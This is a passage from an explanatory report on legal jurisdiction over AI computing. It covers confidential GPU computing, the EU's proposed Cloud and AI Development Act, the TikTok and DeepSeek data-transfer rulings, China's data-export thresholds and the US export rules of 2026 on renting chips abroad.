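4. **Release of the data.** Only after this check does the customer send the prompt, or the key to its encrypted files. The GPU decrypts the data, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer.

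If everything works, neither the operator's administrators nor other customers on the same server can see the prompt, the answer or the model's weights. The operator still knows who the customer is, when requests arrive and roughly how much data they contain. It can also turn the machine off. If a US court ordered an operator to disclose the German hospital's notes while they were being processed, the operator could produce little more than encrypted data and billing records.

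The customer still has to trust several parties. Nvidia and either Intel or AMD make the hardware, issue the certificates and publish the approved firmware versions, and all three are American. Unlike a cloud company, they don't hold the customer's data, so an ordinary CLOUD Act order to them would yield little, but a flaw or hidden weakness in their products would undermine the protection. The software inside the virtual machine matters just as much, because attestation can prove that a particular program is running but not that it is harmless. If the cloud company's software sends copies of prompts elsewhere, the protected memory doesn't keep them private. The customer needs to inspect the software or have someone it trusts do so.

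The operator's physical access to the servers is another weakness. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. They placed a cheap device between a server's processor and its memory and extracted attestation keys, which an attacker could use to fake proof that a GPU was running in confidential mode. The attack requires skill and someone inside the data center, so it is unlikely to be used to answer a routine warrant. It is more plausible that an intelligence agency would use it with the operator's cooperation.

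### The Cloud and AI Development Act and European gigafactories

The European Commission wants to make some of these distinctions part of EU law. On June 3, 2026, it proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which would sort cloud services for public bodies into four levels. Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* describes them as follows:

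| Level | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Storage and processing on infrastructure in the EU |
| 2 | Demonstrated independence from non-EU countries and a transparent software supply chain |
| 3 | EU ownership and control, with citizenship rules for staff, though the Commission can recognize some foreign providers |
| 4 | Full control over the software supply chain and no interference from a non-EU country |

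Governments would choose a level after assessing the risks. The Commission estimates that only about 1% of public services need level 4. Much more business depends on level 3, which foreign companies could reach if they have no legal duties incompatible with EU law (TGCOM24's *L'Ue vara il piano su Cloud e IA*). The CLOUD Act appears to impose such a duty. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has indicated that the Act makes the stricter requirements "difficult to reach". An EU-US agreement on data requests could weaken that objection.

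The European Parliament's briefing *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), updated on November 18, still describes the act as a proposal, and supporters hope for adoption in late 2027. Critics disagree about whether it goes too far. Peters (2026), in *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation*, presents the objections of CCIA, a trade association whose members include Google. Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, expect it to preserve the status quo, partly because its stricter levels depend on a threat to "public order". Techzine's report supports this view, since only 15 of the 120 points for judging bids would be meant purely to favor European companies. Public bodies could also keep using American clouds if the alternatives were disproportionately expensive.

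Rules on ownership do not create computing power, and Raconteur's *EU Cloud and AI Development Act* warns that the Act could push institutions toward certified providers that cannot support serious AI work. The Commission therefore also wants to triple Europe's data-center capacity in five to seven years and to support "gigafactories", which are very large AI computing centers. In November 2026 Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that Europe plans seven of them for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*. When the Commission announced the program in February 2025, it described sites with about 100,000 advanced AI chips each, so seven would have about 700,000. If each chip were only as fast as an H100, together they would equal about 40% of OpenAI's estimated capacity at the end of 2025. Newer chips are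 considerably faster, but OpenAI's capacity is also growing.

Most of these chips will probably be American, because Europe has no comparable supplier. Under the CLOUD Act, though, the choice of operator matters much more than the origin of the chips. Nvidia does not gain possession of a hospital's files by selling the chips that process them. A gigafactory would therefore avoid most of the exposure to American data requests if it were European-owned and operated, but not if an American company operated it.

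Like Abu Dhabi, Europe would still depend on the United States for new chips, repairs, and software updates. Installed chips would keep working if the US government stopped deliveries, but a frontier data center needs new ones every few years to stay competitive.

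## TikTok, DeepSeek and access to personal data from China

American orders can apply to data in Europe because of who operates the data center. The TikTok case depended instead on where the people who accessed the data were located. TikTok told Irish investigators that it stored European users' data on servers in Singapore, the United States and Malaysia. But engineers in China, employed by other companies in the ByteDance group that owns TikTok, could access the data remotely. In April 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025), or DPC, fined TikTok €530 million, more than 90% of it for that access. The DPC led the case because TikTok has its main European establishment in Ireland. It sent a draft decision to the other European authorities, and none objected.

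### Why viewing data from China was a transfer

When an engineer in Beijing opens a record held in Singapore, the server sends a copy to the engineer's computer. Mondaq's law firm article *TikTok案之后，中企出海欧洲数据跨境合规如何破局？* describes how the computer then loads the data into its memory and its processors work on them briefly. This is processing even if the engineer saves nothing, as it was with the Czech COVID-19 app.

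Viewing the data from China also met the European Data Protection Board's three conditions for a transfer. The GDPR applied to TikTok's Irish company, which made the data available to other companies, and those companies were in China. According to the Data Protection Commission's full decision, *In the matter of TikTok Technology Limited* (2025), 26 Chinese group companies had access as processors until October 2022, and 16 had access after that. If the Irish company's own staff had logged in from Beijing instead, there would have been no transfer, because the data would not have gone to a separate company. TikTok did not dispute that the Chinese companies' access was a transfer.

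The Data Protection Commission called the transfers "systematic, repetitive and continuous". Staff in China used European data for content delivery, research, payments, customer support and moderation, and could see some of it in plain text when their work required it. Approval for access generally lasted up to 12 months.

### What TikTok had failed to assess

China has no adequacy decision, so TikTok relied on standard contractual clauses and had to make its own assessment of Chinese law. It found serious gaps. For example, the National Intelligence Law calls on organizations to "support, assist and cooperate" without defining these terms, and the Anti-Terrorism Law requires internet companies to help with decryption. TikTok still concluded that European data were safe, because it believed these laws did not give Chinese authorities access to data stored abroad.

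Its main expert, Professor Ke Xu, distinguished between a state's power to make laws, its courts' power to hear cases and its officials' power to compel someone to act. Xu wrote that some Chinese laws cover conduct abroad but that none lets officials enforce them there. Ordering an engineer in Beijing to fetch a file from Singapore would compel an act on Singapore's territory, so China would have to ask Singapore for help. Microsoft had raised a similar objection to the US warrant for emails stored in Ireland before Congress passed the CLOUD Act.

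The DPC accepted that Xu's report addressed the risk to data on foreign servers. But TikTok had not considered what happens once an engineer in China opens the data, which are then on a computer there. An official could take them from that computer without requiring anyone to act abroad. TikTok had asked Xu only about data stored outside China, though Xu's report cited a Chinese evidence rule that allows investigators to extract data from computer systems inside the country. TikTok replied, quoting two dictionaries, that a temporary copy was not "storage", but the DPC found that it made no difference whether the copy was called storage.

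The DPC found that TikTok had failed to verify, guarantee and demonstrate protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. It did not find that Chinese authorities had obtained any European data, or decide exactly what Chinese law would let them take. TikTok had submitted a report from the law firm Clifford Chance, which had never seen Chinese authorities compel anyone to disclose data stored abroad. That is some evidence of low risk, but only for such data, which TikTok had already addressed, and not for data open on a computer in China. Moreover, Richardson and colleagues read Chinese law as requiring companies to hand over data wherever it is held.

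The same reasoning applies to AI chips. A company that sends prompts to chips in Malaysia and relies on standard contractual clauses has to assess what Malaysian authorities could do while the model is running, even if the operator deletes every prompt afterwards.

### The orders, the appeal and a second inquiry

The DPC fined TikTok €485 million for the transfers and €45 million for a privacy policy that did not name China or explain that staff there could access data held elsewhere. TikTok corrected the policy in December 2022. The DPC also gave TikTok six months from the end of the appeal period to bring its processing into line with the GDPR or suspend the transfers (Data Protection Commission, 2025).

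TikTok appealed and asked the High Court to pause these orders in the meantime. It told the court the orders would cost it $3 billion (The Irish Times' *TikTok challenge to DPC privacy breach finding opens before High Court*, 2026). Judge Rory Mulcahy granted the pause in November 2025, finding the evidence of financial loss "robust" and the harm to users' rights "far from certain" (Irish Legal News' *Stay on DPC decision granted to TikTok*). The DPC challenged the pause in the Supreme Court and lost in April 2026 (Irish Legal News' *Test for interim stays on regulatory decisions of general effect reformulated*).

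Mulcahy ruled on the appeal itself on June 3, 2026, and upheld both findings of infringement. TikTok had argued that a company needed only to satisfy itself that the data were protected. According to Mondaq's *Verify, Guarantee, Demonstrate*, the judge held that a required assessment must be adequate and that a regulator may check whether it is. The regulator can identify a gap in the company's assessment without having to study the foreign law independently. This leaves the exporter to do the work of assessing that law, and it makes transfers to countries with opaque security laws hard to defend.

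The judge cancelled the corrective orders and sent the question back to the DPC. The DPC had refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law and had not explained why Project Clover, TikTok's newer program of privacy measures for European data, did not justify a different remedy. These errors did not affect the infringement findings, probably because those concerned TikTok's conduct up to May 2023, while the orders governed its future conduct. At the end of June the DPC was reconsidering the ban (The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026)).

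Bateman, in *Data transfers at the Irish courts*, describes the €530 million in fines as upheld, but seems to be discussing the June 3 ruling, whereas Mulcahy dealt with the fines in a separate judgment on June 30, *TikTok Technology Limited and Anor -v- Data Protection Commissioner* (2026). Even a fine that survives an appeal can take years to collect. Irish courts must confirm each fine before it is payable, and companies have paid barely €20 million of the roughly €4.5 billion the DPC has imposed, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026).

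TikTok also faces a second inquiry. Throughout the first, it had maintained that it stored no European data on servers in China. In April 2025 it told the DPC that it had discovered in February that some European data had been stored there. It later said it had deleted the data. The first decision covers only remote access, so the DPC opened a new case in July 2025 (Data Protection Commission's *DPC announces inquiry into TikTok Technology Limited’s transfers* (2025)). The DPC is examining whether the storage was lawful and whether TikTok met its duty to cooperate with the regulator. TikTok cannot use its argument about servers outside China in this inquiry, because these servers were in China.

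### DeepSeek in Italy, Germany and South Korea

DeepSeek, an AI company based in Hangzhou, became known worldwide in January 2025 through its R1 model and a free chat app. DeepSeek disclosed in its privacy policy that it stored users' data in China. The company had no establishment in the EU, so no single data protection authority took the lead, and each could act for its own country.

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, was the first to act. On January 28, 2025, it asked DeepSeek which personal data it collected, on what legal basis, whether it stored the data in China and what it had used to train its models. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. This argument was weak, because the GDPR covers foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. The Garante called the reply wholly inadequate. On January 30, a day after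 DeepSeek's app disappeared from the Italian app stores, the Garante used its emergency powers under the GDPR to order the company to stop processing Italian users' data, and it opened an investigation.

The Berlin data-protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, relied on the GDPR's rules for data transfers. On May 6, 2025, she asked DeepSeek to meet the conditions for sending data to China, stop the transfers or withdraw its app from German stores. DeepSeek did none of these. Kamp concluded that it had given no convincing evidence that users' data had protection in China equivalent to the EU's. The DPC made a similar finding about TikTok.

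Under the European Data Protection Board's guidelines, only a controller or processor can make a transfer, so a person who types a question into a foreign company's app does not make one. In the German case, however, Kamp's office found that DeepSeek passed the data on to Chinese processors. Because DeepSeek was subject to the GDPR, passing on the data could be a transfer even if DeepSeek and the processors were all in China.

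A fine against DeepSeek would have been difficult to collect because the company had no European assets. On June 27 Kamp instead reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. They then had to examine the report and decide whether to remove the app, and a store that knowingly keeps illegal content can lose its protection from liability. The report let Kamp put pressure on two companies with large businesses in Germany, though she had almost no leverage over DeepSeek itself.

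South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission applied Korean law to DeepSeek, which requires consent or another legal ground for sending personal data abroad. DeepSeek appointed a local representative, admitted that it had not paid enough attention to Korean law and suspended new downloads on February 15, 2025. In April the commission found that the app had sent data to companies in China and the United States without getting users' consent or disclosing the transfers in its privacy policy. The commission also found that the app had sent the text of prompts to Volcano Engine, a cloud company in the ByteDance group. DeepSeek said it had used Volcano Engine to improve security and the app's design, and had stopped sending prompts on April 10. The commission told DeepSeek to delete the prompts already sent and to establish a proper legal basis for transfers. Downloads resumed on April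 28.

DeepSeek thus stayed in Korea, the one market where it cooperated. The commission required a legal basis and honest information but did not require DeepSeek to process data in Korea, so the chips stayed in China.

### The same model on European chips

DeepSeek publishes the weights of R1 and lets anyone use them, including commercially. A hospital in Munich can therefore use the model without going through DeepSeek's service. R1 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte each. A server with eight Nvidia H200 chips has 1,128 gigabytes of fast memory, so the model fits on one server with room left for the data it is processing. A French company could run that server in Frankfurt.

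A weights file cannot send anything to China by itself, because the software that loads it controls where prompts and answers go. The French operator can choose that software, inspect it and block outgoing connections. DeepSeek then receives no data, has no contract with the hospital and may not know that the hospital uses its model.

| Question under the GDPR | DeepSeek's own app | R1 run by a French operator in Frankfurt |
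|---|---|---|
| Do data go to China? | Yes, and the transfer needs a legal ground | No, unless someone in China gets access |
| Is there a lawful basis for using the data? | DeepSeek needs one | The hospital needs one, with an exception for health data |
| What must people be told? | DeepSeek must explain its purposes and transfers | The hospital must explain its purposes and name the operator or describe it by category |
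| Who is responsible for security? | DeepSeek | The hospital and the operator, under a written contract |
| Did the developer train the model lawfully? | DeepSeek must answer | The hospital still has to look into it |

The last question remains because moving the chips does not change how DeepSeek made the model. In an opinion of December 2024, the European Data Protection Board found that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. Whether it is depends on how likely it is that someone could extract the data. Hamburg's data-protection authority had argued a few months earlier that a language model contains no personal data, so storing one is not processing. Under the Board's view, an operator may be processing personal data simply by keeping the weights on its server.

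The Board also expects an organization that uses someone else's model to check appropriately whether the developer trained it unlawfully. The check should cover where the training data came from and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. The hospital can look up decisions against DeepSeek, but it has no practical way to examine the training data. Many American models present the same difficulty.

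Remote access can also remove the benefit of moving the chips. If the French operator hired a support company in Shenzhen whose staff could read the prompts, the hospital's data would again go to China, and the TikTok decision would apply almost directly. If an American cloud company ran R1 in Frankfurt, the CLOUD Act would apply to any data it kept.

### China's rules on sending personal data abroad

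China also restricts exports of personal data. Its main statute is the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, and in March 2024 the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, relaxed the rules for smaller exports. According to Mondaq, Chinese law, like the GDPR, treats remote access from abroad as an export. Unlike the GDPR, it sets thresholds based on the number of people whose data a company has sent abroad since January 1 of the current year.

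| People whose data a company exports in a year | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100,000, with no sensitive data | None of the three official procedures |
| 100,000 to just under 1 million, with no sensitive data | Sign and file the government's standard contract, or obtain certification |
| Fewer than 10,000, with sensitive data | The same |
| At least 1 million, or at least 10,000 with sensitive data | Pass a government security assessment, valid for three years |

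Sensitive data include medical and financial information, a person's movements and anything about a child under 14. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, generally need a security assessment to export personal data, regardless of how many people it covers. So does anyone exporting "important data", a category for information that could harm national security or the economy.

Several kinds of export are exempt from the three procedures, whatever the number of people:

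- Data needed for a contract with the person concerned, such as a hotel booking or a payment abroad.
- Employee data needed for managing staff across borders under lawful workplace rules.
- Data needed in an emergency to protect someone's life, health or property.
- Data collected abroad, processed in China and sent out again, if the company has added no personal or important data from China.

Free-trade zones can also list the data that still needs an export procedure and exempt the rest. An exempt company must still tell people that it is exporting their data, assess the risks beforehand and, if it relies on consent, ask for that consent separately.

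### An invented case: training in Malaysia

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has a chat app with 3 million users in China. It wants to train its next model on their conversations, using chips it rents from an operator in Malaysia, and US export rules allow the rental. If it copies all the conversations to Malaysia, it exceeds the threshold of 1 million people and needs a security assessment. The exemption for contracts probably would not help, because the company can answer a user's question without training a new model on it.

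A smaller sample might avoid the assessment, but sensitive data make this difficult. If one user in 50 has mentioned an illness or a bank account, a sample of 90,000 users would include sensitive data on 1,800 people. The company would then need the standard contract or certification, even though the sample is below 100,000. A sample of 600,000 users would include sensitive data on 12,000 people, and the company would need a security assessment even though the sample is below the threshold of 1 million. The company would have to search the conversations for sensitive data before it knew which rule applied.

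Keeping the original files in Hangzhou and streaming them to Malaysia during training would not solve the problem, since the data would still reach the Malaysian chips. The law does not cover truly anonymous data, so the company could anonymize the conversations, but this is hard to do with free text. It could also train in Malaysia on public text that contains no personal data and use its customers' conversations only on chips in China. If it had users in Indonesia and sent their conversations straight to Malaysia, China's export procedures would not apply, though Indonesian law might.

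Malaysia could also claim jurisdiction, because its Personal Data Protection Act covers foreign companies that use equipment in Malaysia to process personal data in commercial transactions. Malaysian officials could also seize the servers. Under TikTok's reading of Chinese law, the Chinese government would have to ask Malaysia for help to obtain files held there. But if engineers in Hangzhou opened samples of the conversations to check the training run, copies would be back in China, and Chinese officials could demand them directly.

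## US export rules that follow the customer as well as the chip

The chips that the Hangzhou company wants to rent in Malaysia to train its model are also subject to US export rules, even if a Malaysian company owns them and no American takes part in the deal. Many companies had assumed that these rules restricted selling chips to Chinese companies but not renting chips in other countries. Since November 19, 2026, large rentals have required a US license.

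The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the export rules. Its authority depends on the chip as well as on territory and nationality. Mondaq's *BIS Imposes New Controls* explains that the rules cover goods shipped from the United States and some foreign goods made with American technology, software or equipment. They therefore cover the Nvidia chips that TSMC makes in Taiwan, even after the first sale. A company may need a license to "reexport" a chip from one foreign country to another, or for a "transfer (in-country)", which is a change of user or use within a foreign country. A Malaysian operator can break US law by passing a server to the company next door without a required license. Although American officials cannot enter the operator's building, they can stop it from getting more chips.

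### From destination to headquarters

BIS first restricted AI chips on October 7, 2022, in rules aimed mainly at exports to China. According to Mondaq, it was unusual for the United States to act alone, to target one country, and to restrict essentially commercial products. Sellers mostly had to establish where a chip was going, so a Chinese company could still have chips delivered to a subsidiary in Germany, for example, and use them from Shanghai.

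BIS (2023) closed this route with a headquarters test that took effect on November 17, 2023. A seller now needed a license if an advanced chip was "for an entity" that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5, a list of countries under a US arms embargo. The list includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and Hong Kong counts as part of China. BIS also extended its destination rules to more countries, including Vietnam, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) reports that BIS had seen Chinese companies obtain restricted goods through third countries.

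The Biden administration went much further in its last week. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, would have required a license for the most advanced chips almost everywhere. According to Mondaq's *US Department Of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025), it divided the world into three groups:

- **The United States and 18 allies** could receive unlimited chips, except for companies with headquarters in an embargoed country.
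- **Embargoed countries and Macau** would normally be refused a license, as would their companies abroad.
- **All other countries** would each have a default allocation of 790 million TPP, the measure of chip performance in US export rules. This is equivalent to about 50,000 H100s. A country could get more by making security commitments to the US government.

The AI Diffusion Rule also restricted exports of the weights of some advanced models. Companies were due to start complying on May 15, 2025, but that month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS never enforced it and formally repealed it in November 2026.

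In January 2026 the Trump administration relaxed its policy on selling some chips directly to China. Under BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review license applications for these chips case by case. PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* gives the limits as a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies with a TPP of 15,832, the same as the H100's, and AMD's MI325X narrowly qualifies with 20,919. Nvidia's newer B200 exceeds the limit, with a TPP of about 36,000.

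An exporter must also show that there are enough chips for American customers and that production for China will not take manufacturing capacity from them. The buyer must have adequate security procedures, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers* says that the Chinese government has so far blocked H200 imports to protect its own chip industry.

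The repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule had meanwhile left some exporters unsure whether the headquarters test still applied. For the most powerful chips, the rule had moved that test into the section that imposed the worldwide license requirement, which BIS had stopped enforcing. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on May 31, said that the test still applied. A Chinese company's subsidiary abroad still needed a license, because that requirement dated from 2023. The guidance added that legitimate data-center operators could keep using chips they already had "until further notice", but it did not mention renting.

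### The rental market in Southeast Asia

A rental can separate the buyer of a chip from its user. Suppose a company headquartered in Malaysia buys 1,000 H100s, installs them near Kuala Lumpur and rents them to a developer in Beijing. The chips never leave Malaysia. The 2023 rule did not explicitly address whether chips were "for an entity" in China if a customer there only rented their computing power.

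According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand came to be regularly cited among the ten largest importers of AI chips, far above what the size of their economies would suggest. Some of these chips were probably smuggled into China. But operators also built data centers to serve Chinese customers remotely, which seemed to be legal and let those customers use chips they could not buy.

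*Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, a November 2026 ChinaTalk analysis, estimates that chips rented abroad supply about a fifth of China's AI compute. It estimates that they supply about a third of what China can use to train its most advanced models, equivalent to roughly 1.2 million H100s. This share is higher because rented chips tend to be in much larger clusters than Chinese-made ones. These are rough estimates. In April, using an earlier model, ChinaTalk estimated that rented chips supplied more than a third of all Chinese compute. ChinaTalk also cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which finds signs that four Chinese laboratories used Nvidia's Blackwell chips for six leading models. Chinese companies could obtain those chips only by renting or smuggling them.

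Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* reports that the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by an overwhelming majority in January 2026, but the Senate has not passed it. The administration then acted without a new statute when BIS (2026) announced an interim final rule "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Such a rule takes effect before the public comments on it, and this one is open for comment until January 19, 2027.

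The table shows how successive rules apply to three sales of 1,000 H100s. Germany is the foreign location because it is not subject to the extra destination requirements that now cover Malaysia.

| Who buys the chips | October 2022 rules | Since November 2023 | Since November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company in Shanghai | License needed | License needed | License needed |
| That company's German subsidiary | No license needed | License needed | License needed |
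| A German operator that rents all of them to the Shanghai company | No license needed | Disputed | License needed |

### The limit of 12 million TPP

The main provision of BIS's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026, RIN 0694-AK50), is Section 744.24 of the export regulations. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center abroad if the supplier knows that the data center gives, or will give, companies that meet the headquarters test access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP".

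TPP, or total processing performance, is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Multiplying by the number of bits keeps a chip from getting a higher score just because it uses shorter numbers, which are quicker to process. Aggregate TPP is the sum for a group of chips.

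National Law Review calculates how much hardware exceeds the limit:

| Hardware | Approximate TPP of each unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

A data center with 757 H100s has 11,984,824 TPP, just below the limit, and one more H100 would put it over. This is a very small cluster by the standards of leading developers. At the power use of the servers described earlier, 758 H100s would draw about one megawatt before cooling. They would need more than four years for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, even with no time lost. They could still fine-tune a model or answer requests for a modest number of users. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let one customer buy more than twice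 as much computing power each year without a license.

The limit applies to the computing power available to the restricted companies, not to the data center's total. An operator with 100,000 H100s could rent 700 to Chinese companies without a license under this provision, but an operator with 800 would need one if it rented all of them to Chinese companies.

Splitting the chips among several buildings does not necessarily help, because the limit also applies across "linked data centers". The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that these are sites networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital connection is enough. Suppose an operator rents 400 H100s to Chinese companies at each of two sites:

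- **Separate sites:** each provides 400 × 15,832 = 6,332,800 TPP, so both are below the limit.
- **Linked sites:** together they provide 800 × 15,832 = 12,665,600 TPP, so the operator exceeds the limit.

Cloud companies often connect data centers in this way to cope with busy periods and equipment failures. Microsoft's flex routing, for instance, balances Copilot requests between continents, and a similar system might make distant sites count as linked. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating computing for the restricted companies from computing for everyone else. This could keep them below the limit, but they would lose some of the flexibility that makes a large cloud efficient.

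A customer might also try to stay below the limit by using many operators. If a Chinese company rented 700 H100s from each of 20 unconnected operators, it would have 14,000 chips, and no single operator would exceed the limit. Training one model on all of them would require connections between the sites that could make them count as linked, but each site could run inference separately. The rule therefore seems better suited to limiting large training runs than inference spread across many sites.

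### Whose chips they are, and what the seller must know

Section 744.24 applies to data centers in any foreign country, including US allies. A company based in Beijing meets the headquarters test, and so does its London subsidiary. American operators get no exception, so if Microsoft rented 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to a Chinese company, the same limit would apply as if a Malaysian operator had rented them out.

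BIS wrote the rule as a control on exports, so it doesn't cover chips inside the United States. A Chinese developer can therefore rent chips in Virginia without triggering Section 744.24, but renting the same number in Frankfurt would trigger it. This is odd, since the US government has territorial jurisdiction over a data center in Virginia and could regulate it more easily. ChinaTalk expects the government to address the gap.

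A supplier needs a license only if it has "knowledge" of the restricted use. In export law this includes awareness of a high probability, so a supplier cannot avoid liability by failing to ask obvious questions. National Law Review describes what BIS expects the supplier to do:

1. Get information from the data center about how it checks its own customers.
2. Find out whether companies or people in the listed countries own or control any of those customers, directly or indirectly.
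3. Keep this information so that it can show it to BIS.
4. Treat a missing or inadequate answer as a red flag. Unless the supplier resolves the problem, BIS will presume that it knew of the restricted use.

These checks go further than the headquarters test. A Singaporean startup with a large Chinese investor may have no parent company in China, but the supplier still has to examine the investor's stake. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) concludes that BIS appears to interpret "ultimate parent" broadly, to include control as well as ownership. BIS wants to stop Chinese companies from avoiding the rule by reorganizing or creating nominally independent firms.

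The rule also covers some of the customer's own customers. If the startup rents 1,000 H100s in Malaysia to train a model for a company in Beijing, the chips count as "for" that company. BIS treats supplying a finished model to a Chinese company the same way. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give operators the right to the information they would need to check for either case.

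A change of use can trigger a license requirement after a lawful sale. Suppose the Malaysian operator buys chips for local banks and, a year later, rents them to the Hangzhou company. BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, even though the chips have not moved. The operator then needs a license, even if another company imported the chips. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that anyone who supplies chips without a license must warn the recipient about this requirement.

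### Existing customers, recommender systems and five countries

Data centers that already provided a "significant" amount of computing power to the restricted companies have 90 days to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions". VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that BIS guidance of December 1 sets the deadline at February 17, 2027. BIS will consider applications case by case but has not published the factors it will weigh, so an operator with a Chinese customer has little basis for predicting the result.

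The legal effect of missing the deadline is also uncertain. The law firm WilmerHale points out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that the rule does not specify which prohibition an existing provider would violate by continuing. The rule also does not define "significant" for this purpose, although BIS seems to mean more than 12 million TPP. A threat to cut off future chips may still be effective, since an operator that cannot replace its equipment will gradually lose customers.

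The license requirement does not apply to computing used only for "commercial recommender systems", if the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. These systems rank, filter or suggest products, services or content. For example, ByteDance could use chips in Malaysia to choose which videos TikTok shows, but not to run a chatbot, because systems that generate new content do not qualify. BIS justifies the exception by saying that recommender systems do not pose the same threat to national security. A chip's use is harder to check than a company's address, because the same chip can run both recommender systems and chatbots.

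A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips will be used for. BIS sees an unusually high risk in these countries that chips will be diverted to forbidden users. A recipient with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States is exempt if the supplier reports the shipments every month. Shipments to the United Arab Emirates also need a license unless everyone involved has prior approval, according to Holland & Knight.

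Together, these provisions treat two operators in Malaysia quite differently:

| | Malaysian operator | American operator |
|---|---|---|
| Importing H100s for local customers | License needed | No license, but monthly reports |
| Renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company for training | License needed | License needed |
| Renting 500 H100s to a Chinese company | No license for the rental, if the sites are not linked to others that exceed the limit | The same |

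The American company that summarizes the German hospital's patient notes also rents chips in Malaysia to a Chinese company for training. If that rental exceeds the limit and BIS refuses a license, the American company will have to reduce the rental or risk losing its supply of new chips. The hospital has done nothing that US export law restricts, but its service could be slower if the American company cannot expand.

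The rule also affects customers of chip factories. A Chinese company can avoid buying from Nvidia by designing its own AI chip and paying a foreign foundry to make it. BIS has now reduced the ways foundries and packaging companies can show that such a chip needs no license. Some of these ways depend on where the designer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so two similar chips from the same TSMC plant can require different treatment. The change affects non-Chinese companies too. Holland & Knight notes that designers in Israel will face immediate disruption unless they already have approval.

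### Moonshot's canceled deal and Malaysia's response

Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, was among the first to react. It rents the chips it trains its models on and prefers foreign providers. Days after the announcement, it abandoned a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

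Moonshot has released a major model about every six months. It expects this interval to grow to a year or more if it loses all its foreign computing power, a person familiar with its operations told Reuters, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. The person estimated that its next flagship, Kimi K4, could slip to around mid-2027, and said that capacity available in China could not make up for the loss. These forecasts come from an unnamed source and assume a complete loss of access, which is not yet certain because Moonshot's suppliers can apply for licenses.

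Moonshot has also looked for chips in Europe. Before the rule appeared, Tom's Hardware reported that the company was discussing clusters of at least 8,000 GPUs for inference and had asked about training capacity. Moving from Indonesia to Europe avoids the new destination requirement but not Section 744.24. If the chips were B200s, 8,000 would provide 288 million TPP, 24 times the limit.

The rule's effect on Zhipu, a Chinese developer also known as Z.AI, is harder to isolate. The company planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but was already behind schedule, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). One source said the new rule could delay the release until early 2027 or later. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told VOA that restrictions on distillation would affect updates to existing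 models sooner, while the loss of rented chips would do more to hinder the large training runs needed for new flagship models.

In November 2026 Malaysia's trade minister said that data centers would have to disclose their GPU imports and electricity use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The figures would help the government estimate how many chips the country has and how much power they need. They would not show who rents the chips, which a supplier has to find out under the US rule.

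Malaysia also has a reason to cooperate with Washington. BIS plans to monitor countries that tolerate evasion, and lists import restrictions, tighter limits on chips and sanctions on foreign companies as possible responses. But if Malaysia enforced the US rule, it would turn away business that its own law may allow. A Malaysian operator with permission from its own government would still need any license the US requires.

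### Were the earlier rentals illegal?

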